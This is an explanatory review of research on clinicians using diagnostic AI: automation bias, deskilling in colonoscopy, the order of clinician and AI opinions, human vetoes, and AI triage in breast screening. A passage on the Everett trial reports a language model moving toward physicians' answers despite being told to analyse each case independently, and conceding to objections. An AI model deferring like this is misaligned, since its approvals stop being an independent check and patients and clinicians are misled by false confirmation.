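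Doctors may be less willing to change an answer once they have committed to it, so an experiment that asks for their answer before showing them the system's advice could understate how much they defer to the system in ordinary work.

The best-known summary of the older research, a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, found that erroneous decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians would get 30% of cases wrong unaided, erroneous advice would raise that to about 38%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a later review by Lyell and Coiera for the 26% figure, and cites Goddard's review for a different result, that clinicians let wrong advice overturn a correct judgement in 6 to 11% of cases.

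Rosbach and colleagues counted both kinds of change in pathology. They showed 28 experts 20 images of tissue and asked them to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test.

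Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (7%) changed from right to wrong in line with a wrong prediction, and 29 from wrong to right in line with a correct one. By this count, the advice spoiled slightly more decisions than it corrected. Yet the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Both results can be true because a correction from 80% to 60% reduces the average error without crossing the 25% line, while a change from 24% to 26% crosses the line but barely affects the average.

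Some of the 38 spoiled estimates and 29 corrections may have nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one week could easily estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so it cannot show how many estimates would have changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information one has already seen. In their statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. An expert who had estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would end up at roughly 29%, ignoring the model's constant term. Averaging two independent opinions is often sensible, so a weight near one half is not necessarily a bias. More worryingly, experts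 also moved towards poor predictions, although less than towards good ones.

### Following wrong advice

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists made a very large number of commission errors. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

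| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap is between the radiologists' accuracy with right suggestions and their accuracy with wrong ones, so it includes both the help from right advice and the harm from wrong advice. It does not measure how far their accuracy with wrong advice fell below their unaided accuracy.

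The performance gap between the most and least experienced radiologists was less than three percentage points when the software's suggestions were right, but nearly 26 points when they were wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists only while the software was working well might therefore conclude that its juniors were as safe as its seniors.

Sánchez points out that the proportion of wrong suggestions was far higher than in systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. Rarer errors would do less harm in total but would also give radiologists less reason to doubt the suggestions.

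Commission errors also occur in patient care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants such as warfarin.

Researchers have since tested how physicians respond to deliberately wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly assigned half, the recommendations contained serious errors in three cases. NEJM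 Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians who received unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice (adjusted difference 14.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases. If all the harm occurred in those cases, the errors lowered the share of correct diagnoses there by nearly 30 percentage points before adjustment.

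The trial had no group without AI, so part of this difference may come from help that the second group did not get. It also had no untrained physicians, so, as Sánchez notes, it shows that the course did not prevent the problem, but not whether the course reduced it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation, with 223 healthcare professionals, in which incorrect AI support lowered accuracy significantly below baseline. This supports the idea that wrong advice can be worse than none. The review also reports that correct support increased the probability of a correct decision tenfold, which must refer to odds unless the professionals were right less than a tenth of the time on their own.

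In 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a setting closer to ordinary practice, in which doctors received spoken suggestions while questioning a simulated patient. It also reported signs of overreliance.

Doctors can also rely on a model too little. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed good suggestions. If so, the main loss was missed corrections, and a warning that made them more sceptical of the model might have made their diagnoses worse.

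Some evidence from real consultations is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial, tested whether doctors helped by a chatbot called PreA were copying its assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a few serious commission errors, which would hardly change the notes as a whole.

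### Missing what the software missed

Omission errors are harder to count than commission errors because the software gives no advice to accept or reject. Researchers have to find cases that the software missed and compare how clinicians with and without it handle those cases.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast screening service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This drop of 32 percentage points matches the "32%" in Hall's account of missed cancers in the previous section, and both accounts probably describe the same study. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

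Merely expecting help may reduce vigilance. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which people detected significantly less when they expected computer support.

The benefits can outweigh these losses. In a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, also covered by Sánchez, radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading. Radiologists in the AI group probably made some omission errors, but they still found more cancers overall.

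A safeguard against commission errors may not prevent omission errors. A hospital could require doctors to give a reason for accepting each recommendation, but a doctor whose patient's warfarin is missing from the drug list would see no warning and have nothing to justify. To find the missing drug, she would have to ask the patient what he takes, whatever the screen shows.

### Experience and time pressure

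Experience seems to protect clinicians only partly. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance on the AI from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its prediction). Reliance fell by 0.06 from each of four experience bands to the next. That made a difference of 0.18 between experts with under five years of practice and those with more than 15, but only two of the 28 experts had under five years. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment still rated most mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong.

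Pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident in their AI-assisted answers relied on it more. The second result may mean that agreeing with the AI made them more confident. A doctor's stated confidence in an AI-assisted decision is therefore poor evidence that she has checked it.

Rosbach and colleagues also limited the pathologists to ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI's advice changed 19 of 280 estimates from right to wrong with the time limit, and the same number without it. These wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Under the limit, the weight pathologists gave the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight they gave their own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

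Nineteen estimates per condition are too few to determine whether time pressure makes these errors more common. A countdown also differs from the usual source of pressure in a laboratory, a long list of waiting cases. In other fields, some studies find that people rely more on automation under time pressure, while others find that they rely on it less.

### Do doctors get worse without the software?

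Automation bias affects the decisions clinicians make while using the system. Deskilling weakens their ability to work without it, which matters during a computer failure or cyberattack, as the computer scientist Catherine Menon told the Science Media Centre. Deskilling also matters while the software is running, because a doctor who can no longer find a lesion herself is unlikely to notice that the software has missed one.

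Colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, is a good procedure for studying deskilling. The doctors who perform it, called endoscopists, look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. AI systems help by marking possible growths on the screen during the examination.

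Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system then switched on automatically on randomly assigned dates and stayed off on the others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

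The random assignment applied only to the days after the AI arrived. The comparison that suggests deskilling is between the periods before and after its arrival, and other things also changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not know why more than a third of the patients needed the examination, so they could not fully adjust for differences between the patients.

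The examinations done with AI add to the doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the AI had helped as usual and only unaided skill had declined, the assisted rate should probably have been higher than the rate before AI. Lower detection both with and without AI would be expected if the patients or the workload had changed. It could also occur if the endoscopists had become less attentive in all examinations and the AI made up for only part of this.

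Some of the drop may also have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it had started highest, at 39.7%, and by less than average at the two centres where it had started lowest. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, was almost unchanged at about six per 100 examinations, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a meaningful decline.

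Even if the AI caused the decline, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts doctors with decades of experience could lose it in three months and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves think the endoscopists may have become less motivated and focused without AI. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI. Their own study lacks data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which could have helped show whether they had become less thorough.

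If using AI makes endoscopists worse on days without it, a trial that compares days with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this might explain part of the improvement in earlier randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. The size of the exaggeration depends on whether deskilling is real, which their study cannot establish.

In a letter replying to the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of unaided ability can be acceptable. If software reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to other parts, such as inspecting the bowel's blind spots. They consider the loss unsafe only when a hospital does not preserve the skills its doctors need if the software is unavailable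 or wrong. In the same set of letters, three of the study's authors describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for better trials.

### Studies that found no decline, and some that found learning

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

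| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while it was on. After it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced group's apparent improvement, from 31.9% to 36.3%, disappeared almost entirely after adjustment (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their patients in the last phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, so there were probably more polyps to find.

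For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). At their starting rate, the lower end of that interval would mean a drop of about five percentage points, so the Norwegian study does not rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. The study also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not show a decline if doctors who rely on AI mainly overlook the smallest growths.

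The two studies also differed in that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This would fit a loss of vigilance better than a loss of skill. The effect would still matter to a hospital that intends to keep using the software, since its doctors would remain in the position of the Polish ones.

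*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes a longer study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years at one centre. After the centre introduced AI, detection without it did not decline. Endoscopists whose initial detection rate was at least 25% improved, while those with lower initial rates did not change significantly. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. The research team also included developers of the software. The editorial also says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 endoscopists in that study were highly experienced.

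Trainees may have more to gain. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The retrospective study had only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could account for the result. The fall in red alerts at Penda Health may be another sign that clinicians learn from feedback.

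Research outside medicine is less encouraging. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those prompted to use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others.

The contrast may come from how much of the work the software leaves to the learner. A box around a polyp shows a trainee what she overlooked in the image she is examining, but she still has to decide what it is. An assistant that writes code can do the part of the task that an engineer would have learned from. If so, a language model that comments on a doctor's own plan should teach her more than one that writes the plan for her, but nobody has compared how the two affect doctors' skill when they work unaided.

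### Remedies that researchers have tested

Teaching people about automation bias has had mixed results. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* describes a flight simulation in which people who had learned about the bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that most attempts to counter the bias, including training, prompts to verify, and exposure to the automation's failures, had little success. Wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had taken a 20-hour course. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that combined a lecture with a chatbot exercise for second-year medical students, but such a pilot cannot show whether the students will resist wrong advice years later on a busy ward.

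Accountability has somewhat better support. According to *Check the box!*, making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in flight simulations. Crews were just as prone to it as individuals. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a second doctor will catch the software's mistake, especially if both see the same screen.

Holding hospital doctors accountable could also discourage them from checking the software's recommendations. If managers question only the doctors who override the software, agreeing with it becomes the safe choice. To encourage checking, managers would also have to review cases where doctors accepted a wrong recommendation.

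To counter deskilling, van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly work or train in simulations with the AI switched off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic sessions without AI for trainees. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

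The Polish results are a reason to doubt that unaided work is enough to maintain skill. After AI was introduced, those endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than most hospitals would schedule, yet their detection fell. If the AI caused the fall, the unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided sessions might work better with feedback, for example if a colleague or the software reviewed the recording afterwards and showed the doctor what she had missed.

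Separate records would help hospitals notice a decline, but only across a group of doctors. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 28% of unaided colonoscopies on average could, by chance, record anywhere from about 22% to 34% in a year of 200 examinations. A real drop of six points would therefore be hard to detect in one doctor's annual figures. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Poland, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period, and more if its doctors' rates varied widely.

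## Who should decide first, and who should have the last word?

A hospital that uses both a clinician's judgement and a decision system's output must decide which comes first and which prevails when they differ. The first answer may influence the second, and giving either one the final say means it can override a correct answer as well as a wrong one.

| Arrangement | How a wrong decision gets through |
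|---|---|
| AI first, clinician decides | The AI is wrong and she follows it, or it is right and she overrules it |
| Clinician first, AI checks | She is wrong and the AI misses the error or gives in to her, or she dismisses its objection |
| Both answer independently, then someone settles disagreements | Both make the same mistake, or that person picks the wrong answer |
| AI chooses which cases get more attention | The AI rates a dangerous case as low risk and the remaining clinician misses it |
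| AI acts alone | The AI is wrong |

The last arrangement has the fewest ways to fail, but whether it is the safest depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many of its errors a clinician would have caught.

### The first trials left the order open

In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a study conducted in late 2023, physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of them could use GPT-4 whenever and however they liked, alongside their usual references. As the previous section described, access to GPT-4 barely raised their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group. The researchers suspected that physicians didn't know how to question the model effectively.

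Goh and colleagues' second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested patient management decisions rather than diagnoses. This time, physicians who had GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional references, and took about two minutes longer per case. They did not score higher than GPT-4 alone.

Later trials have generally been more favourable. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite reviews in which clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied a lot between studies, and unfavourable results may have gone unpublished.

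### AI first or clinician first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the cases and scoring of the 2024 trial but fixed whether the physician or the model gave an opinion first. They randomly assigned 70 American physicians to two groups, both using a customised version of GPT-4. In the AI-first group, the physician gave the model the case and read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the clinician-first group, the physician answered using ordinary references, pasted the case and answer into the model, read its opinion, and then kept or revised the answer. In both groups, the model could also produce a table comparing the two opinions and critiquing each diagnosis.

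Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. This difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 percentage points), and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points.

Both scores were better than the 75% that physicians achieved without AI. That baseline comes from the first answers of the clinician-first group, so those physicians' improvement includes anything they would have gained by looking at the case again. After they consulted the model, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

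On those same two parts of the task, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the clinician-first group (1.1 to 16). Seeing the AI's opinion first may have helped because the model was better at these cases than the physicians, averaging 87% on its own. Anyone who relies on the first opinion they read will do well if it is usually right, but the same habit would lower their score with a faulty model. Everett and colleagues did not plant wrong advice, so their trial cannot show which order protects better against it.

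### Did the AI move towards the clinician?

The researchers also checked whether the physician's answer influenced the model, which was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a random sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the model received the physician's answer first and 3% of those where it did not. The list contained all of the physician's suggested next steps in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

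The difference in diagnoses, about 14 cases against one, is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison was not planned in advance, and the 3% is puzzling because physicians in the AI-first group had read the model's list before answering and might have been expected to borrow from it more often.

A system can reasonably move somewhat towards a clinician's view, because her opinion is evidence. But a second opinion that already incorporates the first can't be used to check it. Everett and colleagues link this tendency to how developers train language models. Part of the training rewards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with.

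Deference may also explain why Penda Health's first tool sometimes endorsed a clinical officer's mistake, but the model could have made the same mistake independently. Running the model again on the same notes without the officer's plan would help separate the two explanations.

An exchange in the Everett trial illustrates another difficulty. The model described a patient as having a fever, and a physician objected that the case did not mention one. The model immediately conceded, correctly, since the patient's temperature was only 99.6°F (37.6°C). But a model that accepts every objection would have conceded just as quickly if the physician had been wrong.

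### Why a checker that gives in is of little use

In a hypothetical example, clinicians write 100 treatment plans, 20 of which are wrong. An independent checker objects to 16 of the wrong plans and 8 of the right ones. Other checkers would object to the same plans if they worked alone, but they drop half or all of their objections after seeing the clinician's opinion.

| | Independent | Drops half its objections | Drops all of them |
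|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans it objects to | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Right plans it objects to | 8 of 80 | 4 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Share of objections that are correct | 67% | 67% | No objections |
| Share of approved plans that are wrong | 5% | 14% | 20% |

The clinician would have trouble noticing this fault. The tool's objections are as reliable as before, and there are fewer of them, so it may even seem better. But its approvals are less informative. Approval by the independent checker cuts the chance that a plan is wrong from 20% to 5%, while approval by the most compliant one leaves it at 20% and may still make the clinician more confident.

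Software can prevent a physician's answer from influencing the model's. In the Everett trial, physicians pasted their answers into the model together with the case. The model was instructed to answer independently, but it did not reliably do so. A system could instead run the model on the case alone, save its answer, and then compare that answer with the physician's. The physician could still influence the model through her notes, which contain only the symptoms she asked about and thought worth recording.

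### Committing to a view, and arguing against it

Asking clinicians to record their view first is meant to reduce automation bias. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, cite earlier research in which steps that slowed people down or challenged their decisions made them rely less on automated advice. A hospital can also use the recorded views to count how often the system corrects clinicians and how often it misleads them.

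Having the clinician decide first takes some time. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the clinician went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Among physicians who followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds and statistically significant. A minute and a half is a lot in a clinic where visits last ten minutes. A busy doctor could also meet the requirement to decide first by typing the first diagnosis that came to mind. Some hard stops failed in much the same way, because people filled them in carelessly.

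A system can also present arguments for more than one answer. Fregosi and colleagues designed an experiment in which clinicians and medical students diagnose five cases with a single AI recommendation, then five with two competing diagnoses, each backed by a persuasive argument. Some participants get both diagnoses from one system, while others get one from each of two competing systems. The researchers had no results when they described the experiment. Everyone sees the single recommendations first, so any improvement could be partly due to practice.

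A clinician can compare two good arguments for competing diagnoses, but at least one of the diagnoses is wrong. If she can't check the claims against the patient, she may pick whichever argument is better written.

Language models can also exchange and revise opinions before the clinician sees anything. Bokov and colleagues had models write separate opinions in the roles of different specialists and then revise a joint report. The joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five shared criteria, although the scores came from another language model, calibrated against physicians' ratings. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computing, because asking one model several times and combining its answers can also help. Bokov and colleagues also warn that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority opinion. A clinician who sees only the consensus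 would then miss that opinion.

### Settling disagreements between independent opinions

If the clinician and the AI each answer without seeing the other's opinion, neither answer can influence the other, and their disagreements show which cases need another look. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on who does it.

If a clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, an AI does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then in 100 cases both will be right in 72 and both wrong in two. They will disagree in the other 26, and the AI will be right in 18 of those. A second clinician who settles 80% of the disagreements correctly brings the total to about 93 right answers, compared with 90 from following the AI every time. If the second clinician settles only 60% correctly, the total is about 88. The second clinician therefore improves on the AI alone only by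 settling more than 69% of the disagreements correctly.

The clinician's mistakes and the AI's are seldom independent, since a blurred scan or a misleading history can lead both to the same error. If both were wrong in six cases instead of two, they would disagree in only 18, and the second clinician would have to be right in 78% of those to improve on the AI. Nothing would alert her to the six shared errors. The same problem affects systems that read a clinician's notes, because anything the clinician left out is missing from both opinions.

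### When the system is far more accurate

These calculations become uncomfortable for clinicians when the system diagnoses much better than they do. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, software that guides a language model through a diagnosis step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the software chooses what to ask the patient, selects tests based on the answers, and keeps revising its working diagnosis.

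In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version. One model plays five doctors, each with a different job: keeping a ranked list of diagnoses, choosing tests, controlling costs, checking for consistency, and challenging the others. The challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. This resembles Fregosi and colleagues' idea, except that the argument happens inside the software.

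The test cases came from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusually difficult ones. Each simulation began with a two- or three-sentence summary. The physician or the AI then asked questions and ordered tests. A second language model had access to the whole case file and revealed a finding only in response to a specific request.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results from *Science*:

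| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

Access to references raised the physicians' score by more than half, so the size of the AI's lead depends a good deal on the conditions. The physicians also worked individually, and the study did not include specialist teams. In practice, a generalist would probably call a specialist about one of the very hard cases. The emergency cases are the better guide to everyday work, and there the gap narrowed from 47 percentage points to 33, which is still large.

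### What simulated cases leave out

In Nori and colleagues' simulation, when someone ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the second model invented a plausible result, because an answer of "not available" would have been a hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of the model's replies, found problems in eight, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

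But the simulated patient never forgets when the pain started, never gives two doctors different answers, and never refuses a biopsy. Nobody has to feel an abdomen and decide whether it is tender. Every case also ends in a diagnosis notable enough for a journal to publish, but many patients in ordinary practice have something minor that goes away undiagnosed. A system that pursued rare diseases in those patients would order tests they didn't need, and these cases cannot show how often that would happen.

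A study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to clinical practice by using cases from the hospital's emergency department. An OpenAI model offered diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, and it matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model worked from information that clinicians had gathered. MAI-DxO, by contrast, had to choose its own questions, but it asked them of a simulated patient.

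Microsoft plans to combine the two in a study at the same hospital. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. That should show whether the system remains accurate with real patients. To find out whether it helps patients recover faster or reduces errors, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors use it with patients whose doctors don't.

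### Does a human veto add or remove errors?

A common safeguard is to let the clinician overrule the system whenever she disagrees. Whether this reduces errors depends on how well she chooses. If *s* is the chance that the system is right, *c* the chance that she turns a wrong answer into a right one, and *w* the chance that she turns a right answer into a wrong one, her veto reduces errors only if:

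c × (1 − s) > w × s

If a system is right 90% of the time, a clinician reviewing its answers must be nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one just to avoid adding errors overall. Suppose she corrects half of the wrong answers but also overrules a tenth of the right ones. In 100 cases, she removes five errors and adds nine. If she overruled only 3% of the right answers, she would add about three errors and reduce the total. The required ratio is about five to one for a system that is right 83% of the time, and 99 to one for a system that is right 99% of the time.

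The trials so far provide little evidence that clinicians manage this. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial scored slightly below the model alone, though the differences were not statistically significant. Health workers in the Nigerian study described earlier were only slightly better than chance at picking the advice that would improve their plans.

A larger study found a wider gap. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 Chinese physicians write treatment strategies for difficult lung cancer cases. The strategies were scored from 0 to 100 against a senior doctors' panel's requirements for what a sound strategy for each case should cover. Physicians averaged 53 points unaided, 61 with a search tool, and 66 with a system called MCE. On the same cases, MCE alone scored 19 points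 higher than the physicians using it.

This doesn't show that the physicians made good plans worse, because the score measures how fully a strategy states what the panel wanted, and a physician may leave out a contingency that she would deal with if it arose. Each physician also wrote nine strategies, so some may have been less thorough. Several of the study's authors work for the company whose model underlies MCE. But the system's answers were shorter than the physicians', so length does not explain its higher score.

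Average scores also count all errors equally. A veto that replaced nine adequate antibiotics with slightly worse ones and stopped one fatal dose would increase the number of errors but still be well worth keeping. A clinician sometimes has information the system lacks, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug on the medication list. An override based on a missing fact is more likely to be right than one based on a different reading of the same facts. The system could prompt her to enter the fact and then reassess the case, provided it doesn't automatically accept her override.

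Some disagreements are about how much risk to accept rather than about accuracy. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma imagine a 68-year-old whose symptoms suggest either a heart condition or a less urgent stomach problem. The AI advises admission and the doctor prefers outpatient follow-up. Even if the AI's estimate of the risk is better, whether that risk justifies a hospital stay depends on what the patient wants and perhaps on how many beds are free. There is a good case for giving the more accurate party the last word on the probability of a heart condition, and the patient and doctor the last word on what to do about it.

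### Letting AI decide who needs a second reader

The best-tested division of labour comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial mentioned in the previous section, which compared this practice with AI-supported reading. In one group, AI scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on the riskier examinations the software also marked suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

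The AI mostly determined which mammograms a second person would read. It did not diagnose or clear anyone. A person still looked at every mammogram, and radiologists decided which women to call back.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
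| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. They are the best available measure of what the readers missed, though they also include some cancers that grew quickly after the examination. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore supports the claim that women lost little or nothing by having fewer readers, but it is only weak evidence that they benefited.

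The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been found then at a later stage, so finding them early is useful. Others might never have caused the woman any harm, in which case her treatment was unnecessary. Both kinds raise the sensitivity, and later screening rounds will be needed to tell them apart.

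The reduction in work is clearer. In an earlier analysis of the trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, and false alarms did not increase significantly. A hospital could use the time saved to shorten its waiting lists or to spend longer on difficult images.

This arrangement is weakest when the AI scores a cancer as low risk, because only one radiologist reads the images and she has already seen the reassuring score. The interval cancers suggest that radiologists did not miss such cases often enough to cancel the benefits. But this result applies to one AI product in a well-run screening programme, and a less accurate score would assign second readings to the wrong women.

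### Systems that act alone

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and the damage can cause blindness if untreated. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no result.

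*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinal damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had such damage, it would refer 87 of them, miss 13, and refer 84 other patients who didn't need it.

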